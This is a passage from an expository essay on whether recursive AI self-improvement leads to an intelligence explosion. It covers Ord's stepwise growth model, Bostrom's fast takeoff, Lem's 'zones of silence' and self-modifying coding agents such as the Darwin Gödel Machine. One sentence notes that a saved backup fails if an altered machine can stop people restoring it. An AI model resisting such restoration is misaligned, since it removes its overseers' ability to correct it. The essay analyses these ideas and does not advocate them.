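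If the improvements keep halving like this, even an infinite chain of machines ends up only about 21% more intelligent than where it began. Diminishing returns don't always impose a ceiling, though. If the improvements are 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10%, a quarter of 10% and so on, intelligence eventually passes every limit, but doubling takes about 620 generations and a hundredfold rise takes about 60 billion billion.

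Chalmers expects returns to increase, if anything. A designer with 10% more ability might make breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, who he thinks was only modestly more able than an average person, but who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. He adds that even if returns diminish, a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

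### What decides whether gains compound

Yudkowsky treats this as a question about investment. An AI can put its work into faster chips, more chips or better algorithms, which then let it do more work. He asks how large the returns on this "cognitive reinvestment" are, and uses the *k* of Fermi's reactor as a metaphor for three possible answers.

If *k* is well below 1, the result is a fizzle. For example, suppose an amount of work *w* improves the AI only by log(*w*), because each further gain needs exponentially more effort. If the AI reinvests the gain, the next total is log(*w* + log(*w*)). When *w* is 1,000, the successive results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy. If *k* is well above 1, the result is an explosion.

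The historical evidence that Yudkowsky collected in 2013 doesn't favour a single answer. The straight-line rise of chess ratings suggests low returns. But Intel's chips improved exponentially, and faster than its research spending, which also grew exponentially. The number of scientific papers grew exponentially too, yet it was doubtful that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Yudkowsky concludes that no one growth law covers all these cases, and that a good theory would have to explain why they differ.

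He expects high returns from AI mainly because strong self-improvement would let it use its discoveries to improve its own mind, which people have never been able to do. Human evolution also suggests that better brains don't need exponentially more effort, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This evidence is weaker because it concerns how hard it is for evolution to improve brains, and AI is a different kind of system with a different designer.

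Bostrom expressed the same issue as a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's discussion of the relevant chapter, explains why a "crossover" point matters, after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself. Smarter systems then supply more effort, which makes them smarter still.

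Suppose that after the crossover, optimization power is proportional to intelligence, *I*. Growth then depends on how recalcitrance changes:

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance ... | Rate of growth is proportional to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| halves | *I*² | Infinite intelligence by a fixed date |
| stays the same | *I* | Exponential growth |
| doubles | a constant | Growth in a straight line |
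| quadruples | 1/*I* | Ever slower growth, with no upper limit |

Bostrom's best-known calculation belongs in the first row. It assumes that the developers' effort alone would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months, and that the AI contributes as much as they do at the crossover, with its contribution then growing in proportion to its intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2024), reports that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows about a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

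The result of the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that recalcitrance falls. One participant in *Superintelligence 6* found Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance weak. That case relied partly on "overhangs", meaning existing resources that an AI could start using at once, such as spare computers or a library of text. An AI can use these up only once, so they could produce a sudden jump but not a lasting trend.

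### The case for diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough evidence for the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. Most advocates expect AI to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, so growth would have to stay fast for a long time. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years.

One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove the problem, because the remaining ideas are themselves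 difficult.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, like the one that slow experiments would create for a fast-thinking AI. Mining materials and building factories take time, and physical laws limit how small chips can get and how much energy they can use. Finally, more computing power doesn't bring proportionately more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

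These reasons undermine Chalmers's example. Turing worked when computing was new, so nobody had yet found the easy ideas. A large return at that point is evidence about early returns, but little evidence about returns after dozens of rounds of improvement. Thorstad also doubts that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, since the evidence that Turing was a great designer is what he designed. Both criticisms are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

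Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom only partly succeeds. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement. He concluded from the history of computing that it was falling, assuming that AI had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant and that the recalcitrance of hardware had increased. But whether it increased depends on the unit. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. A doubling took 18 times as much effort at the end of that period as at the start, but each added transistor took about 165,000 times less, so recalcitrance measured per transistor fell steeply. The stronger objection to Bostrom is that transistors are a poor measure of intelligence.

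There is also a general reply to the argument that ideas get harder to find: the number of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The parameter *λ* ≤ 1 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and *β* > 0 accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, *A* grows more slowly than exponentially.

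Now let *A* be how efficiently AI uses its computing power, and suppose AIs do the research. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.4, each doubling of *A* makes the next one 32% harder, but the doubled workforce gets 62% more done, so each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If *λ* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer. Growth can therefore accelerate despite diminishing returns if *λ* is larger than *β*, but not if it is smaller.

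This answers Thorstad's point about ideas but not his point about bottlenecks, which the equation leaves out. A bottleneck that limited AI research to ten times its present speed would prevent endless acceleration, but as Ord notes, it would still allow a decade of progress every year.

### Ord's model of growth by steps

Equations like Bostrom's and Jones's treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI could benefit from each tiny advance the instant it was made. But a better design helps with the next one only after somebody has built it, so Ord's paper, published in August 2026, models the chain in separate steps.

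Let *A*(*n*) be the AI's ability after *n* generations. The next generation's ability is

*A*(*n* + 1) = *A*(*n*) + *f*(*A*(*n*))

where the function *f* gives the gain that an AI of a given ability can make. Generation *n* takes a time *T*(*n*) to complete, and this generation time can change along the chain. The date when generation *n* is ready is the sum of all the generation times up to that point.

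Ord asks when such a chain has a finite-time singularity, meaning that ability passes every finite level before some fixed date. It does so exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times *T*(1) + *T*(2) + *T*(3) + ... add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.
- The gains in ability add up to infinity, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition.

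If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can be complete by any given date, and because each adds a finite amount, ability is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, ability can never rise above the starting level plus that total, however many generations there are. But if the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations fit into a limited period, and ability passes any given level before that period ends.

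Three imaginary chains show how the conditions work:

| Gain in each generation | Generation time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | Any | Ability never rises by more than 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, ... | Ability passes every level within 4 years |
| *A*², which grows enormously | Always 6 months | Ability is finite at every date |

In the chain with halving gains, the total gain in ability goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and never exceeds 2. This limit holds however fast the generations are, even if infinitely many took place in a single afternoon.

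The chain with equal gains comes from a 1985 paper by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. He supposed that computers double in speed every two years, and that AIs running on those computers take over improving them. After the first doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The generations finish after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, and infinitely many finish within 4. Ord's theorem shows that ability does not have to double for this result. A gain of one point per generation is enough, though the generation times still have to shrink.

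The chain with a fixed generation time starts with an ability of 1 and adds the square of its current ability every six months. Its ability is 2 after six months, 6 after a year, 42 after eighteen months and 1,806 after two years. It is over 10 trillion after three years and has 209 digits after five. It stays finite because only ten generations fit into five years and each adds a finite amount.

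The corresponding continuous equation, in which ability grows at a rate of *A*² per six months, gives infinite ability after six months. In the stepwise chain, the first successor is finished at that same time, with an ability of 2. The infinity comes entirely from assuming that the AI can use its improvements before anyone has finished building the system that contains them.

### What step size does and doesn't decide

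In Ord's model, large steps are neither necessary nor sufficient for a finite-time singularity. The chain that gains a single point each generation reaches a singularity, while the chain with enormous and growing steps never does. Shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are also enough if the generation times fall fast enough, because they add up to infinity, although very slowly.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not fall fast enough, because they also add up to infinity. Ord uses two extreme chains to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the *n*th generation takes, say, 1/*n* of a year and multiplies ability by 2^*A*, but there is no singularity. The second chain does have a singularity, even though its *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to ability, because that generation takes very slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 of a year.

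But the chain with a singularity won't necessarily be ahead on any realistic date. If both chains start with an ability of 1, each completes four generations in about two years. The chain without a singularity then has an ability that is a 620-digit number. The other has an ability of about 3, and its singularity is still almost a century away. An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, a rapid and very large increase, doesn't require a singularity.

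Small steps can produce a given increase as fast as large ones if they are quick enough. A hundredfold gain takes 49 improvements of 10%, or 463 of 1%. If each 1% improvement takes a tenth as long as a 10% one, the smaller steps get there slightly sooner. The relevant measure is the doubling time, which combines the size of the steps with how long they take. However, the doubling time isn't enough to determine whether there will be a singularity. The chain with six-month generations has none, even though its doubling time shrinks towards zero, because each generation still takes six months.

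So growth can be faster than any exponential without leading to a singularity. In continuous models, this happens only in a narrow range of cases, such as when the rate of growth is *A* log(*A*). In Ord's model, it is the normal result of accelerating gains unless generation times also fall towards zero. Ord points out that if an AI's ability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it could keep accelerating in this way for ever and still be finite at every date. Under many economic models, the same three months would suggest that it was heading for infinity.

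The theorem also depends less on the choice of scale than most claims about intelligence do. If ability grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so switching between the two can't create or remove a singularity. But the choice does matter when a measure has a maximum. Suppose an AI fails at half its tasks, its successor at a quarter, the next at an eighth, and so on. The number of tasks per failure goes 2, 4, 8 and has no limit, while the success rate goes 50%, 75%, 87.5% and can never exceed 100%. If infinitely many of these generations fitted into four years, the number of tasks per failure would have a singularity, but the success rate would just level off at 100%. The AI would have stopped making mistakes on those tasks, though it might still be bad at everything else.

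### Limits on time and ability

Ord's model is useful for working out what drives an explosion, but he doesn't expect anything to become infinite. Real machines will stop following the model at some point, most clearly because generation times can't fall indefinitely. In Solomonoff's example, the 26th generation would have to be finished in under two seconds, and the 60th in about a tenth of a nanosecond, the time light takes to travel 3 centimetres.

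In practice the limit would come much sooner. AI systems can improve the software around a model, such as its tools and prompts, in seconds. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. An AI could concentrate on the fastest of these kinds of improvement, but Ord expects the gains from rewriting the surrounding software to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better methods can shorten training, though probably not to nothing.

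A minimum generation time makes a singularity impossible, however large the steps are. Suppose the first generation takes a year, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and each improves ability by 10%. Without a minimum, ability becomes infinite after ten years. If no generation can take less than a month, ability after ten years is only about 23 times its starting level. From then on it roughly triples every year, which is still very fast.

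Ability may have a ceiling as well. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Well before that point, an AI could reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would be exponential while people do the research, then accelerate as AI shortens the generation time. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth would become exponential again at a faster rate, then level off as ability approaches its ceiling. The model treats ability as a smooth scale with no obstacles between levels, so it can't show whether a chain might get stuck partway up.

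Thorstad draws a warning from population research. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to the history of world population and found that, if the trend continued, the population would be infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations later projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Whether a chain has a singularity depends on all its generations, so it can't be determined from the early ones alone. The first 24 generations of the example above, which take more than nine years, are identical with and without the one-month minimum. An observer would have to know what sets the generation time and how far it can fall to tell the two versions apart in advance.

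## Whether some levels of intelligence have to be skipped

Real minds may not fit the smooth scale of ability in Ord's model. If a mind slightly larger than the present one doesn't work at all, a chain of small improvements will stop there, however quick each step is.

### Three meanings of skipping

Skipping a level can mean designing a machine without first building the weaker ones below it. This is a choice, usually made to save time.

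Skipping a level can also mean passing through it too fast for anyone to act. A machine at that level exists, perhaps for an afternoon, but its successor replaces it before anyone has time to study it or decide whether to continue the chain.

Finally, a chain may have to jump over a level because no working mind can exist there. Only this would make skipping necessary. AlphaZero skipped the human levels of chess in both of the other senses, but it didn't jump over any of them, because it was briefly a mediocre player.

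A level of intelligence is probably not empty if a working machine exists above it. The makers of a level-3 designer could give it less time to think, or replace some of its answers with those of a level-1 machine, until its average results fell to level 2. Many chess programs have difficulty settings that work this way. But a level-1 machine may still be unable to reach level 2, because every design it could try on the way up fails.

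### Passing quickly through the human range

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky called the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein, parochial. His own scale begins with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and continues far beyond them. The two humans are close together because their brains have the same parts and differ only in minor adjustments, while a human brain differs far more in design from a chimpanzee's. When Yudkowsky showed a diagram of this scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be much further along.

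Yudkowsky's scale measures distances between designs, not time, but if progress along it is steady, AI will take a long time to reach the village idiot and very little time to get from there to Einstein. Bostrom took up the comparison in *Superintelligence*, where he also described a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days. That would leave people almost no opportunity to respond.

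Language models allow a rough check. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, counts as the chimpanzee, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, counts as the village idiot. These labels are crude, since GPT-2 could write sentences and GPT-4 knew more facts than any person. Getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years. If the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is a tenth as long, AI should have covered it at the same pace in about five months, by August 2023.

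It took much longer than that. Three years later, the best model could beat human experts at choosing AI experiments, but by then companies had released a long series of models that people had used and tested. Yudkowsky has since said he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from one level to the other.

This record is evidence against AI passing quickly through levels of intelligence while people do most of the work of improving it, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does the work. At the rate of improvement on *TasteVal* before December 2025, a model would take 28 months to go from half an expert's efficiency to twice an expert's. At the rate since then, it would take six months, which is still long enough for people to notice and act. One more acceleration of the same size would reduce this to under six weeks, and another to about eight days, though neither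 is guaranteed.

Yudkowsky's claim about design has held up better than the conclusion about time. The best language models and much weaker ones share most of their architecture and training methods, much as Einstein's brain had the same parts as anyone else's. But a small difference in design can take years to discover, and if the difference is mainly one of size, companies first have to buy chips and build data centres.

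Rapid gains could also come at a higher level of intelligence. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that around Einstein's level, small increases in intelligence bring large increases in what a mind can achieve. It compares brains whose inherited settings are 5.4 and 6.4 standard deviations better than average, which on a bell curve are roughly one person in 30 million and one in 13 billion. Doubling the computing power used to train an AI seems a bigger change than that, yet it might not turn the equal of a great physics professor into the equal of Einstein. Either abilities start to build on one another at about that level, or human brains gain more from small changes than current neural networks do. Only the first explanation is a reason to expect AI to speed up there, and the comparison doesn't show which is right.

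### Lem's zones of silence

The fullest description of a level of intelligence that minds can't occupy is in *Lecture XLIII* (1981), a work of fiction by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem that appears in English in his *Imaginary Magnitude*. The lecturer is Golem XIV, a supercomputer that the American military built to plan wars, which it refused to do. Golem tells its human audience that it is only a little above them, and that a series of barriers separates it from much higher minds.

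Golem agrees with Yudkowsky that geniuses differ very little from average people in brain structure, and compares genius to the luck of being dealt a complete suit at cards. It places the barriers above human genius. If someone could keep enlarging a human brain, its IQ would climb past 400 until the brain entered a "zone of silence", where it is too large to go on working as the weaker mind it was but can't yet work as the stronger mind it might become. If it comes out at the top, it is far more intelligent than before. More zones lie above that one, and Golem doesn't know how many.

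Natural selection can't take a species through a zone of silence, because the zone would paralyse the animals and every generation has to survive. Golem got through by dividing itself into two parts, so that one could rebuild the other and look after it until it worked again. Natural selection never provides that kind of care.

Golem couldn't know beforehand whether it was entering "a trap or a tunnel". According to Golem, one can prove that no theory is general enough to answer this for every kind of brain. As a precaution, it set up a program to revive it if it got stuck. It later realised that it had simply been lucky, because a mind that gets stuck falls apart irreversibly and the program wouldn't have worked.

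In the story, Golem XIII took a different route into the first zone, climbed higher than Golem XIV and then got stuck. Its engineers had no idea what was happening and diagnosed a "schizophrenic defect". Another computer, Honest Annie, has passed through one more zone than Golem XIV, and people can no longer hear anything from her.

A mind can also get through one zone and still reach a dead end. Fish gave rise to amphibians, amphibians to reptiles, and reptiles to mammals. Insects were locked into external skeletons, so they produced an enormous number of species but never became anything else. Similarly, a mind that comes out of one zone stronger has no way of telling whether its new form can get through the next.

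Golem therefore can't plan even one full level ahead. A mind can describe itself only with the means available at its own level, and designing the next level always takes richer ones. Golem compares this to a club whose membership fee is always more than the applicant has on him. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because each higher level requires still richer means.

In *Rozum wyzwolony*, Owczarek treats Golem as an example of the technological singularity and connects the idea to Good and Vinge. But Lem's chain of machines is much less dependable than Good's, in which each machine can build the next, because any machine in Lem's may destroy itself in the attempt. It is unclear how far Lem believed in this picture. On his official website, Lem.pl, he says he shares many of Golem's views about the accidental creation of humans, but this doesn't settle whether he believed in the zones of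 silence.

### How much a gap would matter

Golem admits that it doesn't know why the zones exist. Its main argument is an analogy with Gödel's theorem. Some mathematical truths can't be reached by any series of proofs from a given set of axioms, and likewise some forms of intelligence can't be reached by any series of small genetic changes.

The analogy only partly supports Golem's argument. A mathematician can reach one of those truths by adding an axiom, just as a machine that used T0 could write the program for a machine that used T1. But the mathematician can't prove from the old axioms that the new one is sound. Gödel's theorem is therefore a better model of Golem's uncertainty about what lies ahead than of its paralysis, which it models poorly. Even if no theory covers every kind of brain, a good theory of one kind could still exist.

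Engineers have met something like a zone of silence. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft found that an image-recognition network with 56 layers made more mistakes than one with 20, even on the pictures it had trained on. When they added shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers, a network with 152 layers did better than shallower ones. The barrier came from the network's design rather than its level of ability, so changing the design was enough to get past it. If most barriers are like this, a chain of self-improving AIs that gets stuck needs a new idea more than a bigger jump in intelligence.

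Golem's solution also resembles ordinary engineering. Engineers can build an aircraft even though it can't fly when half-built, because they don't rely on it to keep them in the air. Similarly, a designer that builds a separate successor only needs the finished version to work. Zones of silence are a much greater threat to a mind that edits itself while it is running.

Exact copies remove much of the remaining danger. Golem couldn't have been revived, but engineers can save a neural network's weights and restore them when a change fails. Suppose that one attempt in ten leads through a tunnel, the rest lead into traps, and nobody can tell which is which. A mind that can try only once has a 10% chance of getting through, while a designer that can restart from a copy has a 90% chance within 22 attempts. Each failure still uses up time and chips, and a backup is useless if the altered machine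 can stop people from restoring it.

Dead ends that appear late are harder to escape. If a design allows only three more improvements, its makers may not find out until three generations later. They then need a version from before the wrong turn, which is one reason some self-modifying programs keep an archive of earlier versions.

### Kelly's ladder and landscape

In *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly compares levels of intelligence to unevenly spaced rungs on a ladder. A mind might be able to jump four levels but not five, or it might build a smarter mind that can't make the next jump. Kelly doesn't claim to know where the gaps are.

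On such a ladder, a chain gets stuck if the gaps grow faster than the designers' reach. Suppose the rungs are at heights 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If each designer can build something up to 3 units above itself, the chain will get from 1 to 2 to 4 and stop there, because the next rung is 4 units away. If each designer's reach equals its own height, the chain will never get stuck.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues for scepticism by comparing intelligence to a searchlight that picks out new discoveries. An explosion would require each increase in intelligence to extend the beam by more than the distance to the next discovery grows, and the author sees no good reason to assume that it would. But nobody has measured how fast the beam or the distance grows, so there is no good reason to assume the opposite either.

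Kelly also classifies minds by what they can do about a mind greater than themselves:

1. A mind that can imagine a greater mind.
2. A mind that can imagine a greater mind but can't design one.
3. A mind that can design a greater mind.
4. A mind that can create a greater mind, which creates a greater one in turn, and so on.
5. A mind that can't design a greater mind but can build a platform from which one emerges.

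In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, Kelly warns that people confuse their ability to imagine a greater mind with the ability to make one, and suggests that they may be hardly better placed than chimpanzees to do so. He calls the evidence that a mind can create its superior "negative and bleak", with Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov the only promising sign. This is out of date for particular skills, since people have now built machines that surpass them at many. But Kelly is still right that even if humans can create some minds greater than their own, a chain of creation that starts with humans may not be able to reach every possible mind.

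Of the minds on Kelly's list, the one that builds a platform is most like today's AI developers. Kelly added it after conversations with the historian George Dyson, and they thought the web and Google were already becoming such a platform. Training a neural network is a clearer case, since abilities emerge that nobody designed. Kelly points out that a mind at any stage of the chain could do the same. If the fifth machine didn't know how to design the sixth, it might still be able to create the conditions for it to develop.

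Kelly believes that intelligence grows in many directions, so he prefers to picture it as a rugged landscape rather than a ladder. Each point is a possible mind, and its height shows how well that mind performs its own kind of thinking. A mind that only moves uphill will end up on top of the nearest hill, where every small change makes it worse, even if there is a much higher mountain across the valley. A less perfect mind lower down might have more room to develop.

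Pictures of such landscapes make traps look more common than they are, because a picture has only two horizontal dimensions. A real design has thousands of features a designer could change, and it is trapped only if no change helps. If each possible change independently had a 50% chance of being an improvement, a design with two possible changes would be trapped a quarter of the time, and one with 20 about once in a million. Good designs are harder to improve than this, so traps must be more common than these figures suggest, but having more features to change still makes them less likely.

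### The cost of a leap

A designer that works by trial and error usually needs far fewer tries to advance in small steps than in one leap. Suppose an advance needs three changes, and the designer finds each once in 100 tries. Finding all three at once takes about 100 × 100 × 100 tries, or a million. If the designer can keep each change as it finds it, it needs about 100 + 100 + 100, or 300. With ten changes, small steps take about 1,000 tries and a single leap takes about a hundred billion billion.

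Finding changes one at a time works only if the designer has a reason to keep each one. Suppose the first two changes make the machine better together, but either one alone makes it worse. A designer that rejects every worse version has to find both at once, which takes about 10,000 tries, and then needs another 100 to find the third.

If the designer makes the first change and keeps working on the resulting worse version for ten more tries before giving up, it has almost a 10% chance of finding the second change. Finding the pair then takes about 1,150 tries instead of 10,000.

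| Intermediate forms | Approximate number of tries |
|---|---|
| Every change helps by itself | 300 |
| The first two changes help only as a pair, and the designer tolerates a worse version for ten tries | 1,250 |
| The first two changes help only as a pair, and the designer rejects every worse version | 10,100 |
| Nothing helps until all three changes are present | 1,000,000 |

Bad intermediate forms therefore make it harder to improve in small steps, but a designer needs to skip only those forms, and can sometimes avoid even that by accepting a temporary decline.

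Understanding affects the calculation more than tolerance does. If a good theory raised the chance of getting each change right from one in 100 to one in two, making all three at once would take only about eight tries. *Algernon's Law*, an essay on enhancing human intelligence, similarly argues that people can design packages of changes that are each harmful on their own, while evolution would take aeons to assemble them.

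A designer who understands its subject can therefore skip intermediate forms, while one who doesn't has to depend on useful ones. People who train neural networks are somewhere in between.

### An experiment with evolving programs

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested whether blind search can succeed without useful intermediate forms. They used a system called Avida, in which small computer programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of one 50-instruction program that could only reproduce.

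Programs that evolved the ability to perform any of nine logic functions received extra processing time, so they reproduced faster. The easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and produces a 1 wherever the digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one built-in logic operation, NAND, and performing EQU requires using it at least five times, along with many supporting instructions.

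The researchers then varied which of the simpler functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million for populations that could earn all nine rewards. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs with 50 instructions, so neither group could search more than a tiny fraction of them. The results show that useful intermediate forms made success much more likely. They don't prove that the leap is impossible without those forms, since no successes in 50 populations is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%.

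No single simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. EQU still evolved in at least one population no matter which one or two simpler functions the researchers stopped rewarding, and the drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance. Each of the eight simpler functions was also missing from at least one of the programs that immediately preceded a population's first EQU program. However, EQU never evolved when none of the simpler functions was rewarded.

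Harmful changes sometimes helped too. In 5 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, three of the five programs lost the ability. In one of these, the harmful mutation had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this damaged code, but one further mutation turned it into code for EQU, and their descendants took over the population. The damaged version had survived long enough for that mutation to occur, much as a worse machine might survive if its designer kept it for a few more tries.

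Someone who tested only for EQU would have seen a sudden leap. In 19 of the 23 populations, a single mutation separated a program that could perform it from a parent that couldn't, and in the other four it was a double mutation. But the code behind EQU had built up gradually. In the population that the researchers studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th change in the line of descent and depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. A chain of AI systems could similarly appear to skip several levels of ability while its designs changed only a little at a time.

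Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had biased their result by choosing a complex function that could build on simpler rewarded ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. By the same reasoning, small steps are enough in AI only where the intermediate systems are worth having. So far they usually have been, since companies can sell a model that is only slightly better than the last.

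The researchers also made the leap to EQU themselves, by writing a 19-instruction program that performs it but can't reproduce. They didn't need millions of tries or rewards for simpler functions, because they knew exactly what EQU was and how to construct it from NAND. AI developers know far less about how a network's abilities arise from its weights, so they have to rely much more on machines that work at each stage.

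## What self-modifying programs and successive AI models show

The programs in the Avida experiment changed by random mutation and could not read their own code. Language models can read and write code, so researchers have since built programs that rewrite themselves deliberately. These newer experiments provide evidence about looking more than one generation ahead, because the researchers record every version and all its descendants.

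### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it finds a proof that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes. A tool for running tests, for instance, might help one language model and hinder another. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the proof with an experiment, testing the program after each change.

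The programs are coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model tools and instructions for working on software. The agents could modify only the surrounding program, and the language models (mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) stayed the same. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

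The system keeps an archive of agents, and each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at a benchmark, a standard set of coding tasks, and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts some of the benchmark tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

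An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to *s*/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of working children it already has. *s* rises with *α*, the share of tasks the agent has solved, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))). An agent that solved half the tasks and has one child gets a weight of 0.25, while one that solved 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Every agent has some chance unless it has a perfect score and nothing left to improve.

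After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves an editor that could show part of a file and replace a single passage. They had also begun to attempt a task several times and choose the best solution.

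Zhang and colleagues then changed the rules to find out which parts of the system mattered. (The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks.)

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the agent with the highest score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
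| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the gains. Without it, a bad modification becomes the starting point for every later one, and bad modifications were common. Only 51% of new agents could still edit code in the full system, and only 32.5% could without the archive.

An archive also lets a system continue from an agent that is worse than its parent. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the score fell twice, in rounds 4 and 56, before later agents beat all earlier ones. Harmful mutations had sometimes led to EQU in much the same way. No agent had to predict that a decline would lead to later gains, because the system kept the worse agents anyway and some turned out to be useful.

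Always modifying the best agent so far did worse than the full system, but much better than having no archive. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a system that also modifies its best agent so far, and its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of the same SWE-bench tasks.

The version in which the first agent made all the modifications tests whether improved agents make better modifications. It gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, most of them early on, compared with 30 for the full system. So the improved agents probably did make better modifications, but most of the full system's gain didn't depend on this.

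An agent can make improvements that still work after its language model is replaced, without knowing anything about the new model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The difference was much smaller on Polyglot, where the evolved agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with the same new model and the first agent solved 35.6%.

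### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher score is also better at producing improved agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this and found that an agent's score often didn't match its ability to produce improved agents. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that performed poorly, while some mediocre agents had descendants that performed well.

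Their measure uses the biological idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent *a* is the score one should expect from the best member of its clade by the end of the search:

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)]

Here *a*′ ranges over *a* and all its descendants, *U* is the share of tasks an agent can solve, and E means the average over the ways the search might go. An agent that solves 30% of the tasks, and whose best descendant will probably solve 60%, has a higher CMP than an agent that solves 45% and whose best descendant will probably solve 50%.

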